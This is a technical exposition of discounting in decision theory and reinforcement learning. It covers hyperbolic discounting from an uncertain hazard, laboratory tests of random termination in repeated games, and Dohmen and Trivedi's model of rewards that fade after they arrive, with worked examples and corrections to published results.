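| Delay in days | Hazard known to be 0.1 | Hazard anywhere from 0 to 0.2, equally likely | Exponential prior with mean 0.1 |
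|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.909 |
| 10 | 0.368 | 0.432 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 0.050 | 0.166 | 0.250 |
| 90 | 0.0001 | 0.056 | 0.100 |

The three are almost equal after a day but differ greatly after three months. A process with a hazard of 0.2 per day has only a 0.25 per cent chance of lasting 30 days, while one with a hazard of 0.01 per day has a 74 per cent chance. The chance of surviving a long period therefore depends mainly on the possibility that the hazard is low, which a person who is certain of the average hazard ignores.

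Uncertainty about the hazard produces the hyperbola only if the hazard persists from day to day. If a new hazard were drawn from the same prior each day, the chance of surviving any one day would be 1/(1 + k), or 0.909 at k = 0.1, regardless of earlier days. The weights would be powers of 0.909, and the agent would discount exponentially.

*A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* separates Sozou's explanation into two assumptions: that a person's estimate of the chance of getting a reward falls hyperbolically with delay, and that the person values the reward at its expected value. The second assumption rules out any dislike of waiting. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) adapt the explanation to promises that lack credibility. In their theory, people discount for doubt about whether the payer will keep the promise as well as for pure time preference, and this doubt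 makes the effective discount rate decline with the waiting time.

### Survival as evidence

A person whose taste is hyperbolic will break plans, as Strotz showed, but an agent whose weights are hyperbolic because the hazard rate is unknown need not. With k = 0.1 per day, both agents compare the discounted values of 100 in 30 days (100/4 = 25) and 105 in 31 days (105/4.1 ≈ 25.6), and both plan to wait for the 105.

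Thirty days later, the agent with the hyperbolic taste values the 105 at only 105/1.1 ≈ 95.5 and takes the 100.

The other agent lowers its estimate of the hazard after surviving for 30 days, because survival was more likely if the hazard was low. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by e^(−30λ), the chance of lasting 30 days at hazard λ. The resulting distribution is still exponential, but its mean is now k/(1 + 30k) = 0.025. Waiting one more day therefore multiplies a reward's value by 1/1.025, so the 105 is worth about 102.4 and the agent waits as it planned.

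This holds for any prior. After surviving until day τ, the agent has a chance s(t)/s(τ) of reaching a later day t. Updating divides the weight on every future reward by the same number, s(τ), so the ratios between the weights are unchanged. An agent that updates correctly therefore has no reason to revise its original plan.

Halevy proves a general version for a person who spreads a fixed stock of goods over an uncertain lifetime. If the person updates by Bayes' rule, they stick to their plans exactly when their pure time preference is exponential, whatever the pattern of the hazard. Their overall discount rate at time t is then ρ + h(t), where ρ is the constant rate of pure time preference and h(t) is the hazard. This rate declines with delay if and only if the hazard does. A person can therefore demand a high rate for waiting until tomorrow and a low one for waiting from day 365 to day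 366, and still stick to their plans. Halevy's explanation is that a promise the payer has honoured for a year is less likely to fail in the following week than a new promise is in its first week.

Halevy acknowledges that the argument is difficult to apply to literal death, because the human death rate rises with age after childhood. He answers with a model from demography in which people differ in frailty and do not know their own. Each person's risk of death rises with age, but surviving is evidence that they are robust. If this evidence outweighs the effect of ageing, their estimate of their own risk falls. Whether this happens for real people is an empirical question, and the argument seems stronger for broken promises, which have no equivalent of ageing.

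Sozou's account therefore explains why discount rates fall with delay in a single set of answers, but not why people abandon their plans when they have learned nothing surprising. An experimenter can test whether the hyperbola comes from a taste or from an unknown hazard by repeating the questions after the delay. If it is a taste, the same weights will apply again from the new date, whereas if it comes from an unknown hazard, the weights will be flatter.

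Two related mechanisms do lead to preference reversals. In work by Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin, a reward may arrive before its due date. Halevy explains that impatience then grows as the date approaches, because an early arrival becomes less likely. He also reports Omar Azfar's observation that a constant but unknown discount rate, in a framework used by Martin Weitzman, leads to inconsistent choices. Survival gives no evidence about an agent's rate of impatience, because that rate, unlike a hazard, does not affect whether the agent survives.

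### Learning agents with uncertain hazards

Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, brought Sozou's idea into reinforcement learning. In their model, each episode has a fixed hazard, drawn at the start, that the agent cannot observe. They show that every policy's undiscounted value in this environment equals its value in a safe environment with the corresponding discount function. A hyperbolic discount function can therefore prepare an agent for risks that are absent during training.

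Most learning algorithms cannot use hyperbolic weights directly. They update the value of a state from the value of the next one, multiplied by a constant discount factor, and hyperbolic weights have no constant factor. Fedus and colleagues get round this by writing the hyperbola as an average of exponentials:

∫ β^(kt) dβ = 1/(1 + kt), for β from 0 to 1.

The agent learns a separate set of action values for each of several discount factors, and a weighted sum of these approximates the action values under hyperbolic discounting. Zeb Kurth-Nelson and David Redish used a similar combination in 2009 to model choices by people and animals. Fedus and colleagues used one neural network to estimate all the action values.

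The first test of the method used a small environment called Pathworld, where the agent chooses one of several paths. Path i takes i² steps and gives a reward of i at the end, so longer paths offer larger rewards but expose the agent to more risk. The hazard has an exponential distribution with mean 0.05. The true value of path i is i/(1 + 0.05i²), which is highest for paths 4 and 5, at 2.22 each. An agent that assumes the hazard is exactly 0.05 chooses path 3, which has a true value of 2.07.

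A single discount factor can still lead to a best path, as 0.975 does here, but it gets the values of other paths wrong. At that factor, a path of 100 steps that pays 10 has an estimated value of about 0.8, while its true value is 1.67. Across the paths, the average squared error was 0.002 for hyperbolic estimates that used the correct prior, and between 0.57 and 2.81 for the single factors that Fedus and colleagues tried. When the true hazard instead came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic estimates were only slightly more accurate than those from a well-chosen single factor, with an error of 0.235 compared with 0.266 for β = 0.975.

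The larger test used Atari video games, where adding the method to Rainbow, a strong learning agent, improved its results on 14 of 19 games. Fedus and colleagues then built a version that learned values for the same range of discount factors but chose its actions with ordinary exponential discounting, and it performed about as well. They attribute the gain to learning many values at once, which helps the network form a useful representation of the game, rather than to hyperbolic discounting. This fits their account, in which hyperbolic discounting should help only when the agent cannot learn the hazard in advance, because an Atari game is much the same from one episode to the next.

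*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) criticises the approach because its values and policy do not change with elapsed time. The criticism does not affect Pathworld, where the agent decides only once. In a longer task, an agent that reapplies the original hyperbola at every step behaves as if it had a hyperbolic time preference, and ignores what its survival so far indicates about the risk of termination.

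Schultheis and colleagues use a value function V(x, t) of the state x and the elapsed time t. It weights a reward at a later time τ by s(τ)/s(t), the chance of reaching τ after surviving until t. In the continuous-time optimality equation, the hazard at time t replaces the constant discount rate, and an extra term accounts for how the value changes over time. They train a neural network to satisfy this equation at randomly chosen states and times. They also address the inverse problem of estimating a discount function from an agent's decisions, and demonstrate both methods on two simulated problems.

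The best policy in this setting need not be stationary. Suppose the used-car buyer does not know the dealership's hazard of closing, but believes the dealership will survive until day t with probability 1/(1 + t/2)². This corresponds to a gamma prior over the hazard, with a mean of 1 per day. The dealership's chance of surviving the first day is 0.44. If it is still open after two days, its chance of surviving the next one is 0.64. The buyer's best plan is to use market 1, where a car is certain, for the first trip and market 2 for every later trip. A buyer who assumes the hazard is exactly 1 per day has a constant β of 0.37 and always uses market 1.

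Schultheis and colleagues also found that Sozou's exact hyperbola is unsuitable for endless tasks. The total value of a constant reward of 1 per day is the area under the survival curve, which is infinite for 1/(1 + kt). The prior puts so much weight on hazards near zero that the expected lifetime is infinite. The area under a curve of the form 1/(1 + t/b)^a is finite only if a is greater than 1. Fedus and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only tasks that end anyway.

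### Payoff discounting and random termination in the laboratory

Experimenters cannot run an endless game, so the standard substitute since a 1978 paper by Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan has been a game that may end at random after each round. This method relies on the equivalence between discounting and a risk of termination. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, tested whether people treat the two alike.

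The subjects were 192 students at New York University, who played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In each round, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. In the first 12 games, mutual cooperation paid each player 40 and mutual defection 20, while a player who defected against a cooperator got 48 and left the other with 12. The discount factor or continuation probability was always 0.75. Suppose both players follow a strategy called Grim, cooperating until the other defects and then defecting for ever. Continued cooperation is worth 40/(1 − 0.75) = 160. Defecting immediately is worth 48 now and 20 in every later round, for a total of 48 + 60 = 108. Cooperation can therefore last. In the final six games, mutual cooperation paid only 24, so continued cooperation was worth 96, less than the 108 from defecting.

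Fréchette and Yuksel assigned each subject to one of four methods:

- **Random termination.** After each round, the game continues with probability 0.75. It lasts four rounds on average.
- **Discounting, then random termination.** The players are certain to play four rounds, and payoffs shrink by a factor of 0.75 from one round to the next. From then on, the game continues with probability 0.75 and payoffs shrink no further. It lasts seven rounds on average.
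- **Block termination.** The game ends at random as in the standard method, but players learn this only at the end of each block of four rounds. Rounds after the end do not count.
- **Discounting, then a coordination game.** After four discounted rounds, one final choice between Grim and permanent defection stands in for the rest of the game.

For players who care only about their expected payoff, all four methods offer the same possibilities for cooperation, though this holds for the last method only if Grim and permanent defection adequately represent the rest of the game. The table shows how often subjects cooperated. The all-rounds figures exclude the final choice in the coordination method.

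| Method | First round, cooperation can last | First round, cooperation cannot last | All rounds, cooperation can last | All rounds, cooperation cannot last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random termination | 75% | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Discounting, then random termination | 53% | 25% | 47% | 18% |
| Block termination | 61% | 18% | 41% | 9% |
| Discounting, then coordination | 68% | 18% | 57% | 14% |

Cooperation fell sharply under every method when the payoffs no longer supported it, as the theory predicts. Standard random termination led to the most cooperation, and discounting followed by random termination had the lowest cooperation rate in the first round. Fréchette and Yuksel estimate that 46 per cent of subjects under discounting followed by random termination used strategies that begin with defection, compared with 18 per cent under standard random termination. They estimate that 10 per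 cent used Grim, compared with 32 per cent under standard random termination.

Under the coordination method, subjects did not use the final choice to reward or punish earlier behaviour. In the last three of the first 12 games, subjects in the other three groups were 62 percentage points more likely to cooperate in round five if both players had cooperated in round one than if their partner had defected. The difference was 3 points under the coordination method. Fréchette and Yuksel recommend against using this method to study endless games unless the players can communicate.

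They conclude that people respond slightly differently to payoff discounting and random continuation. The evidence for this is weaker than the gap between 75 and 53 per cent suggests, because the discounted games were also longer. Block termination involved no discounting, yet it reduced first-round cooperation to 61 per cent. The remaining 8-point gap between block termination and discounting is a better guide to the effect of discounting, though these two methods also differ in what players know during the game. The full 22-point gap is also consistent with the theory, which allows both cooperation and defection as stable outcomes under all four methods and does not predict which one players will choose.

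Other experiments suggest that the equivalence often works well enough in practice. Fréchette and Yuksel cite a 1992 bargaining experiment by Rami Zwick and colleagues, in which random termination gave results close to those of earlier experiments with discounted payoffs. They also cite Katerina Sherstyuk and colleagues, who paid subjects only for the last round before termination. Round k is the last with probability (1 − β)β^(k−1), so the expected payment is 1 − β times the discounted sum, and strategies rank in the same order under both, even for subjects who dislike risk. These subjects behaved no differently from those paid for every round.

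Telling subjects the exact continuation probability may not give them a constant β. *Facing the Grim Truth*, which describes an experiment with programmed opponents, notes that people who know the stated probability may still believe that a game becomes more likely to stop as it goes on. In Fréchette and Yuksel's standard games, subjects were also more likely to begin by cooperating if their previous game had been long, although its length had no bearing on the next game.

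## Rewards that fade after they are received

The ordinary discounted payoff counts each reward once, on the day it arrives. If the used-car buyer brings back a car worth 13, the payoff includes 13 times that day's weight, and the car is not counted again. But a car in stock keeps losing value. Dohmen and Trivedi use the term "asset" for a reward the agent already holds, and at every step they multiply its value by a second discount factor γ, which corresponds to the retention factor μ.

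### The past-discounted sum

At step n, a reward from step k is n − k steps old and keeps a share μ^(n−k) of its original value. The agent's assets are then worth

A_n = r_n + μr_(n−1) + μ²r_(n−2) + … + μ^(n−1)r_1.

The past-discounted sum follows the rule A_n = μA_(n−1) + r_n, so updating it takes only the previous total and the latest reward. Rajeev Alur and colleagues introduced the sum for finite sequences in 2012, and Dohmen and Trivedi extended it to processes that never end.

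Dohmen and Trivedi (2021) motivate the sum with an evaluator who gives recent performance more weight. The rewards record how well an agent performed at each step, and A_n is the agent's current reputation with this evaluator. They write that μ may represent the rate at which the evaluator "forgets or forgives". In their example, the agent is a politician and the rewards are popularity ratings. They describe A_n as a weighted average of these ratings, but after many steps its weights add up to nearly 1/(1 − μ) rather than 1. With a steady rating of 50 and μ = 0.9, A_n approaches 500, and multiplying it by 1 − μ brings it back to 50.

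The 2023 paper uses μ to describe how things lose value while someone owns them, such as money under inflation and the dealership's cars. It also interprets μ as the quality of the agent's own memory, and calls the two kinds of loss "morally equivalent" from the agent's perspective.

A_n changes from step to step, whereas an objective has to give each stream a single number. The limit of A_n would be an obvious choice, but it need not exist. If the rewards alternate between 1 and 2 and μ = 0.5, A_n ends up alternating between about 2.67 and 3.33. Dohmen and Trivedi therefore study three other objectives: the lowest level to which A_n keeps returning, which can call for quite different policies, the long-run average of A_n, and its discounted sum

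A_1 + βA_2 + β²A_3 + … = Σ β^(n−1) A_n.

The discounted sum includes an evaluation at every step and gives later evaluations less weight. A car bought on day 3 counts for its full value on day 3, a fraction μ of that value on day 4, a fraction μ² on day 5, and so on. This repeated counting makes sense for a politician who needs support every day, or for a firm that benefits each day from the value of what it owns. It is less natural for a dealer who makes money by selling cars, and the model doesn't include sales.

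### Regrouping the double sum

Each row of the table is one evaluation, and its entries are the weights that the evaluation gives to the first three rewards.

| | r_1 | r_2 | r_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1 | | |
| Step 2 | βμ | β | |
| Step 3 | β²μ² | β²μ | β² |
| Step 4 | β³μ³ | β³μ² | β³μ |

The definition adds the table up row by row. Adding it up column by column instead collects everything that a single reward contributes. The column for r_k begins with β^(k−1), and each later entry is βμ times the one above it, so the column's total is

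β^(k−1) [1 + βμ + (βμ)² + …] = β^(k−1)/(1 − βμ).

The bracket is the same for every reward and comes out in front:

Σ β^(n−1) A_n = [1/(1 − βμ)] Σ β^(k−1) r_k.

The payoff with fading assets is the ordinary discounted payoff divided by 1 − βμ. The terms of the double sum can be added in any order because their absolute values have a finite sum. If no reward exceeds r_max in absolute value, that sum is at most r_max/[(1 − β)(1 − βμ)]. Dohmen and Trivedi get the same result by writing the double sum as the product of two series and applying Mertens' theorem, which gives a condition for such a product to converge.

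They illustrate it with the rewards 3, 4, 5, repeated for ever. At β = μ = 0.5, the ordinary discounted payoff is

(3 + 4 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.25)/(1 − 0.125) = 6.25/0.875 ≈ 7.14.

With retention, the assets are worth 3, 5.5, 7.75, 6.875, 7.44 and 8.72 at the first six steps. Their discounted sum is 9.28, and the remaining steps bring it to 9.52. This equals 7.14 divided by 0.75, which agrees with the identity.

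The identity holds for each individual stream of rewards, whereas discounting is equivalent to a risk of termination only for expected totals. Fading assets multiply the payoff of every run by the same constant, so at β = μ = 0.5, a target of 10 without retention is equivalent to a target of 13.3 with retention.

### What the agent does differently

A policy's payoff with fading assets is its ordinary payoff multiplied by 1/(1 − βμ), a positive factor that is the same for all policies. The two objectives are therefore policy-equivalent, and they also rank inferior policies in the same order. The ordinary problem has an optimal policy that is stationary and does not randomise, so the problem with fading assets has one too.

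In the dealership example at β = 0.9, the best policy was worth about 40.3 when cars kept their value and the payoff counted each car once. If cars lose 2 per cent of their value each day, that figure is divided by 1 − βμ = 0.118, and the payoff becomes about 342. The buyer still goes to market 2. The two markets still tie at β = 0.6, whatever the rate of depreciation.

Dohmen and Trivedi prove that neither rapid nor slow depreciation pushes the agent towards riskier behaviour in such a choice. A car worth 8 and a car worth 13 lose the same share of their value at each age, so depreciation does not change how they compare on arrival. Before the proof, they consider both possibilities, and suggest that slow depreciation might encourage risk because an agent with a growing stock has less to lose from a delay.

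The buyer can also ignore the cars already in stock. If they are worth A at the end of a step, their contribution to later evaluations, discounted to the next step, is

μA + βμ²A + β²μ³A + … = μA/(1 − βμ).

With the same β and μ, this is about 415 for a stock worth 50. No later decision can change it, so a buyer should go to the same market whether the lot is full or empty.

The optimality equation with fading assets is

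V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a)/(1 − βμ) + β E V(s′)].

Retention changes only the reward term. The factor on the next state is still β, because the agent cares just as much about future rewards when its assets lose value quickly.

For a finite model, a computer can solve this equation in time polynomial in the size of the problem. One method is a linear program that minimises a weighted sum of the state values v(s), subject to the linear constraints v(s) ≥ R(s, a)/(1 − βμ) + β E v(s′) for every state s and action a. The linear program printed in the 2023 paper also divides the transition term by 1 − βμ, which does not match the paper's own optimality equation. With one state, a constant reward of 1 and β = μ = 0.5, the correct value is 2.67, but the printed program gives 4. With β = 0.9 and μ = 0.5, the printed program multiplies the expected next-state value by about 1.64 and has no minimum.

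### Learning with fading assets

Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of taking action a in state s. After each step it moves this estimate part of the way towards what the agent has just observed. Dohmen and Trivedi's version is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R(s, a)/(1 − βμ) + β max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. The estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1 under the usual conditions. The agent has to try every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates have to add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. Rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy this.

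The only change from ordinary Q-learning is the size of the reward. Suppose one learner uses ordinary rewards and another uses rewards divided by 1 − βμ, both start with all estimates at zero, and both learn from the same experience. After every update, the second learner's estimates equal the first's divided by 1 − βμ, so both rank the actions identically. A programmer who wants only the best policy can ignore μ and run ordinary Q-learning.

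The theorem is more useful to a programmer who might otherwise train the agent on A_n itself. With A_n as the reward, the same purchase in the same state would produce a high signal when the lot is full and a low one when it is empty. To make the reward depend only on the state and action, the programmer would have to add the value of the stock to the state, which can take infinitely many levels. Training on r_n avoids this problem and leads to the same best policy.

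### Other ways of forgetting

Dohmen and Trivedi assume that assets lose the same share of their value at every step. Real cars and memories may instead lose a larger share at first and a smaller share later. The following calculation extends the identity to such cases and is not taken from either paper.

Let m(j) be the share of a reward that remains j steps after it arrives, with m(0) = 1 and no negative values. At step n, the assets are worth

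B_n = r_n + m(1)r_(n−1) + m(2)r_(n−2) + … + m(n−1)r_1.

As before, take all the contributions of one reward together. The reward r_k enters the evaluation at step k + j with weight β^(k+j−1) m(j). This equals β^(k−1) times β^j m(j), so

Σ β^(n−1) B_n = C Σ β^(k−1) r_k, where C = 1 + βm(1) + β²m(2) + …

If C is finite, the forgetting curve affects the payoff only through C. Since C is at least 1, the ranking of policies does not change. The next table gives C and the resulting payoff for the stream 3, 4, 5 at β = 0.5.

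| What remains after j steps | C | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing after the step of arrival | 1 | 7.14 |
| Half as much after each further step | 1.33 | 9.52 |
| 1/(1 + j), a hyperbola | 1.39 | 9.90 |
| Everything for three steps, then nothing | 1.75 | 12.50 |
| Everything for ever | 2 | 14.29 |
| 5 per cent more after each step | 2.11 | 15.04 |

C can be finite even if assets gain value, as in the last row, provided that they grow more slowly than the forward discount shrinks their weight. At 5 per cent growth, β must be below 1/1.05, or about 0.952. If nothing gains value, C is at most 1/(1 − β), so it is always finite.

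Unlike hyperbolic weights on future rewards, a hyperbolic forgetting curve does not lead a person to break plans, because it starts only when the reward arrives. Every reward of the same size therefore brings the same sequence of later values, and waiting does not change how two such sequences compare.

The values m(j) must not be negative, because C could then be negative too, which would reverse the ranking of policies. Suppose each car is worthless after its first day and costs a fifth of its original value in storage on every later day. At β = 0.9, the discounted storage costs add up to 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 times the original value, so C is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 and each car is a net loss.

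The derivation also requires every reward to fade along the same curve, regardless of later actions, and evaluations to continue forever. Dohmen and Trivedi leave open the case where the depreciation rate depends on the state.

### Two players with fading payoffs

Because the identity holds for every run, it extends to games. In a zero-sum stochastic game, fading multiplies the expected payoff from each pair of strategies by 1/(1 − βμ), so the value of the game is multiplied by the same factor and the optimal strategies stay the same. Dohmen and Trivedi conclude that both players have optimal stationary strategies, which may have to randomise when the players move at the same time but not when they take turns. Computing the value is as hard as in the ordinary discounted game.

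In Renault's first example, where player 1 chooses Top or Bottom, the discounted payoff at β = 0.9 is worth about 7.6 to player 1 before scaling. With μ = 0.5, it is worth 13.8, and player 1 still plays Top with probability about 0.76.

The players can have different retention factors. If β = 0.9 and player 1 has μ = 0.5 while player 2 has μ = 0.9, fading multiplies player 1's payoffs by 1.82 and player 2's by 5.26. This rescaling does not change either player's best replies. The same argument applies to games that are not zero-sum.

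### The long-run average

An undiscounted version of the objective takes the average of the asset values:

(1/n)(A_1 + A_2 + … + A_n) as n → ∞,

with the lowest recurring level in place of the limit if the average keeps oscillating. The example sequence in the 2023 paper leaves out the running sum and divides A_n alone by n. Since A_n never exceeds r_max/(1 − μ) in size, that sequence tends to zero for any bounded rewards. The paper's formal definition averages all the asset values, and its theorem uses that definition.

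To find this average, add up the update rule A_k = μA_(k−1) + r_k over the first n steps. Every asset value except the last then appears on the right-hand side as well, multiplied by μ. Rearranging gives

average of A_1 … A_n = [average of r_1 … r_n − μA_n/n]/(1 − μ).

The term μA_n/n tends to zero, so the long-run average of the assets is the average payoff divided by 1 − μ. Dohmen and Trivedi prove this by induction. The stream 3, 4, 5 has a mean reward of 4, so at μ = 0.5 the assets average 8. The dealership's two markets bring in 4 and 4.33 a day, so if cars lose 2 per cent of their value a day, the average stock is worth 200 or 217. At these levels, daily depreciation offsets what the buyer brings in.

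The usual link between discounting and averaging still holds when rewards fade. As β rises towards 1, (1 − β) times the best discounted payoff with fading assets approaches the best average payoff divided by 1 − μ. A single decision-maker again has an optimal stationary policy, and one policy is optimal both for this average and for every β close enough to 1. These results require μ below 1, because with perfect retention (μ = 1) and positive rewards, the stock and its average grow without limit.

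With two players, the value of the average game also changes by the factor 1/(1 − μ). The Big Match, a game Dean Gillette introduced in 1957, is a counterexample to the 2021 paper's further claim that both players have optimal stationary strategies even when they move at the same time. Play continues as long as player 1 chooses Top, which pays 0 if player 2 chooses Left and 1 if player 2 chooses Right. Once player 1 chooses Bottom, the payment is fixed permanently at 1 per step if player 2 chose Left on that step, and at 0 if player 2 chose Right.

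The average game has value 1/2, and player 2 can hold player 1 to this by tossing a fair coin at every step. If player 1 uses a stationary strategy that chooses Bottom with positive probability, player 2 can play Right at every step, and player 1 will eventually get 0 forever. If the strategy never chooses Bottom, player 2 can play Left at every step, and player 1 again gets 0. Player 1 therefore has no stationary strategy that guarantees a payoff within ε of the value for any ε below 1/2 (Neyman 2026, *The Big Match under translation-invariant charges*).

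The difficulty is easy to miss in the discounted game, where player 1's optimal strategy is to choose Bottom with probability (1 − β)/(2 − β) at every step. This probability is 1/11 at β = 0.9 and 1/101 at β = 0.99, and it approaches zero as β approaches 1. But if player 1 never chooses Bottom, they can guarantee nothing.

The mistake comes from a statement about ordinary average-payoff games, not from fading. Dohmen and Trivedi attribute the statement to Bewley and Kohlberg, but it is too general. Neyman lists some kinds of game that do have optimal stationary strategies: games with perfect information, games in which one player controls the transitions, and irreducible games, in which play keeps returning to every state whatever the players do. The turn-based games for which Dohmen and Trivedi make the same claim have perfect information, so that part of their result stands.

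Player 1 can do well in the Big Match by remembering player 2's moves. Renault describes one such strategy, which David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson published in 1968. Player 1 chooses Bottom with probability 1/(m + M + 1)², where m is the number of times player 2 has played Right minus the number of times player 2 has played Left, and M is a fixed whole number. If M is 10, this probability is 1/121 at the start, 1/36 when Left is five ahead, and 1 when Left is ten ahead. A large enough M guarantees player 1 an average as close to 1/2 as desired in any sufficiently long game. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025) reduces the number of memory states that a near-optimal strategy needs by updating the memory at random.

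This kind of memory is separate from μ. A player with μ = 0 places no value on earlier payments but still needs the count of Left and Right to play the average game well. Dohmen and Trivedi's construction changes how much past payments are worth but leaves each player free to base a strategy on the full history. It therefore does not model an opponent with limited memory of the interaction, although they suggest that discounting past outcomes can do so.

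### One evaluation at a random stop

So far someone has valued the assets at every step. Suppose instead that the dealership has a probability 1 − β of closing each night, whatever has happened before, and that someone values its stock only once, on the last day. Let N be that day. It is day n with probability (1 − β)β^(n−1), so the expected value of the stock on the last day is

E[A_N] = Σ (1 − β)β^(n−1) A_n = [(1 − β)/(1 − βμ)] Σ β^(k−1) r_k.

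The second step uses the identity for fading assets. If the rewards are random and independent of the stopping time, their expected values again replace r_k. For the stream 3, 4, 5 at β = μ = 0.5, the expected final value is 4.76, half the 9.52 obtained by evaluating at every step.

Dohmen and Trivedi mention this reading when they say that the dealer's discounted problem is equivalent to maximising the expected terminal payoff. The two objectives rank policies in the same order, but their values differ by the factor 1 − β. They can differ further for an agent that cares about risk, because the final value depends on when the process happens to stop.

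With perfect memory (μ = 1), the constant is 1 and the expected final value is the ordinary discounted sum. This matches the result for random termination, because an agent that retains everything holds the undiscounted total of its rewards when the process ends. With no memory (μ = 0), only the last reward is left, and its expected value is 1 − β times the discounted sum. The subjects in Sherstyuk and her colleagues' experiment faced this objective when they were paid only for the final round. The table gives the payoffs for the stream 3, 4, 5 at β = 0.5 under both kinds of evaluation.

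| Evaluation | No memory (μ = 0) | μ = 0.5 | Perfect memory (μ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every step, with later steps discounted | 7.14 | 9.52 | 14.29 |
| Once, at a random stop | 3.57 | 4.76 | 7.14 |

The ordinary discounted payoff, 7.14, appears in both rows. The upper row matches Dohmen and Trivedi's 2023 paper, where they treat ordinary discounting as the case μ = 0, in which the agent has "no recollection whatsoever" of past outcomes. In that paper, an agent with perfect memory would maximise the discounted sum of its cumulative rewards. In the lower row, the agent with perfect memory receives the ordinary discounted payoff. Dohmen and Trivedi also use this second reading in their 2021 paper, where they interpret β as the chance that the game continues and say that the players care about the total reward accumulated before termination, which includes every earlier reward in full.

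Both descriptions fit because each counts a reward exactly once, with the same weight. Suppose β = 0.5 and the reward at step 3 is 5. Without memory, the reward counts only in the evaluation at step 3, which has weight 0.25. With perfect memory and a single evaluation when the process stops, it counts in the final total if the process reaches step 3, which happens with probability 0.25. Either way it contributes 1.25. We therefore can't determine from the weights alone whether a discounting agent remembers its past rewards; we also need to know when the rewards are evaluated.

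## When fading memory changes the best policy

In the discounted problem, fading memory does not change the agent's choices if evaluations continue forever, their weights are powers of β, and the value of each evaluation is proportional to the assets. If any of these conditions fails, two agents that differ only in μ may choose different policies.

### A known end date

Take a process that lasts exactly three steps, with no forward discount (β = 1) and μ = 0.5. If someone values the assets only at the end, the payoff is

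A_3 = 0.25r_1 + 0.5r_2 + r_3.

If someone values them at every step and adds up the results, the first reward has a total weight of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, the second 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the third 1. The two methods disagree about which of these streams is better:

| Stream | Valued only at the end | Valued at every step |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 0, 0) | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| (0, 0, 10) | 10 | 10 |

Neither agent has a time preference, but the first looks patient and the second impatient. An observer who mistook the weights for time preference would infer a discount factor of 2 for the first agent, because each step of delay doubles a reward's weight. For the second agent, they would infer 0.86 between steps 1 and 2, and 0.67 between steps 2 and 3.

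The retention factor can now change which choice is best. If the agent can take 10 at step 1 or 6 at step 3, and only the value of its assets at the end matters, the 10 will be worth 10μ² by then. The agent does better to take the 10 if μ is above about 0.77 and otherwise to wait for the 6. A forward discount doesn't affect this choice, because it multiplies the final value by β² whichever reward the agent takes.

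When someone values the assets at every step up to a known last step N, the reward at step k has weight

β^(k−1) [1 − (βμ)^(N−k+1)]/(1 − βμ).

The square bracket is the only difference from the endless case, and it is close to 1 while the end is far away. At β = 0.9 and μ = 0.98, it is above 0.99 for a reward with at least 37 evaluations ahead of it, about 0.72 with ten ahead, and 0.12 for the last reward. A modeller can therefore ignore depreciation only when the end is distant.

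When the process stops at random with a constant probability, a single evaluation at the stop ranks policies exactly as the discounted sum does. A late reward has faded less by then, but the process may stop before it arrives, so a single evaluation does not by itself favour late rewards. A known end date removes that risk, so the evaluation then favours late rewards.

An end date also makes the best policy depend on how much time remains. In the dealership example, suppose someone values the stock once, on a known last day. With two days left, the buyer has time for one day at a market. Market 1 is then better because it gives a certain 8, while market 2 gives an expected 6.5. With three days left, market 2 is better. If cars keep their value, its two chances of finding a car are worth 9.75, compared with 8 from market 1. If cars lose half their value each day, market 2 is worth 6.5 and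 market 1 is worth 4.

A policy can depend on the date without leading people to abandon their plans. In the three-step process, if someone values the assets at every step, the rewards at steps 2 and 3 still have weights 1.5 and 1 when step 2 arrives. People abandon their plans only if the end date keeps moving. For example, a manager might always look ahead to the next three evaluations and have a choice between 10 at step 2 and 13 at step 3. At step 1 she values these at 15 and 13, so she plans to take the 10. At step 2 her weights restart at 1.75 and 1.5, so the values become 17.5 and 19.5, and she waits. A hyperbolic discounter does the opposite, becoming less patient as the choice approaches.

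End-date evaluation is common in practice. *Backward Discounting* (Ray, Vellodi and Wang, 2017) describes someone who hires an agent to manage their business and writes a reference when the agent leaves. If the agent's most recent payments affect the reference most, the agent has a reason to hold money back until late in the job.

They apply the same reasoning to elections. Suppose voters discount the future at the market interest rate. A politician who wants to maximise the utility voters expect at the start of a term should promise them level consumption. If voters decide on re-election by looking back, and remember recent years best, the politician does better by letting consumption rise over the term. A politician who can break the promise will make consumption rise more steeply, because only the backward-looking sum then matters. In that case, if voters' utility is logarithmic and both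 the interest rate and the rate of forgetting are 5 per cent a year, consumption should grow by about 10.5 per cent a year and end a four-year term 49 per cent higher than it began.

### Diminishing returns to assets

Now suppose the process runs forever with β = 0.5 and each evaluation counts the square root of A_n instead of A_n itself. The agent still benefits from more assets, but each additional unit adds less than the one before. The table gives the discounted payoff of receiving 4 at once and of receiving 2 at each of the first two steps.

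| Stream | No retention (μ = 0) | Perfect retention (μ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, …) | 2 | 4 |
| (2, 2, 0, …) | 2.12 | 3.41 |

Without retention, the agent starts from nothing at each step, so it gains from spreading the rewards out. Two separate rewards of 2 contribute √2 + 0.5√2 ≈ 2.12. With perfect retention, the second 2 adds to the first, so both streams give assets of 4 from step 2 onwards. They differ only at step 1, where 4 is better than 2.

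Very little retention is enough to reverse the preference. The two streams are equally good at μ ≈ 0.036, so an agent that keeps 4 per cent of a reward from one step to the next prefers to receive everything at once.

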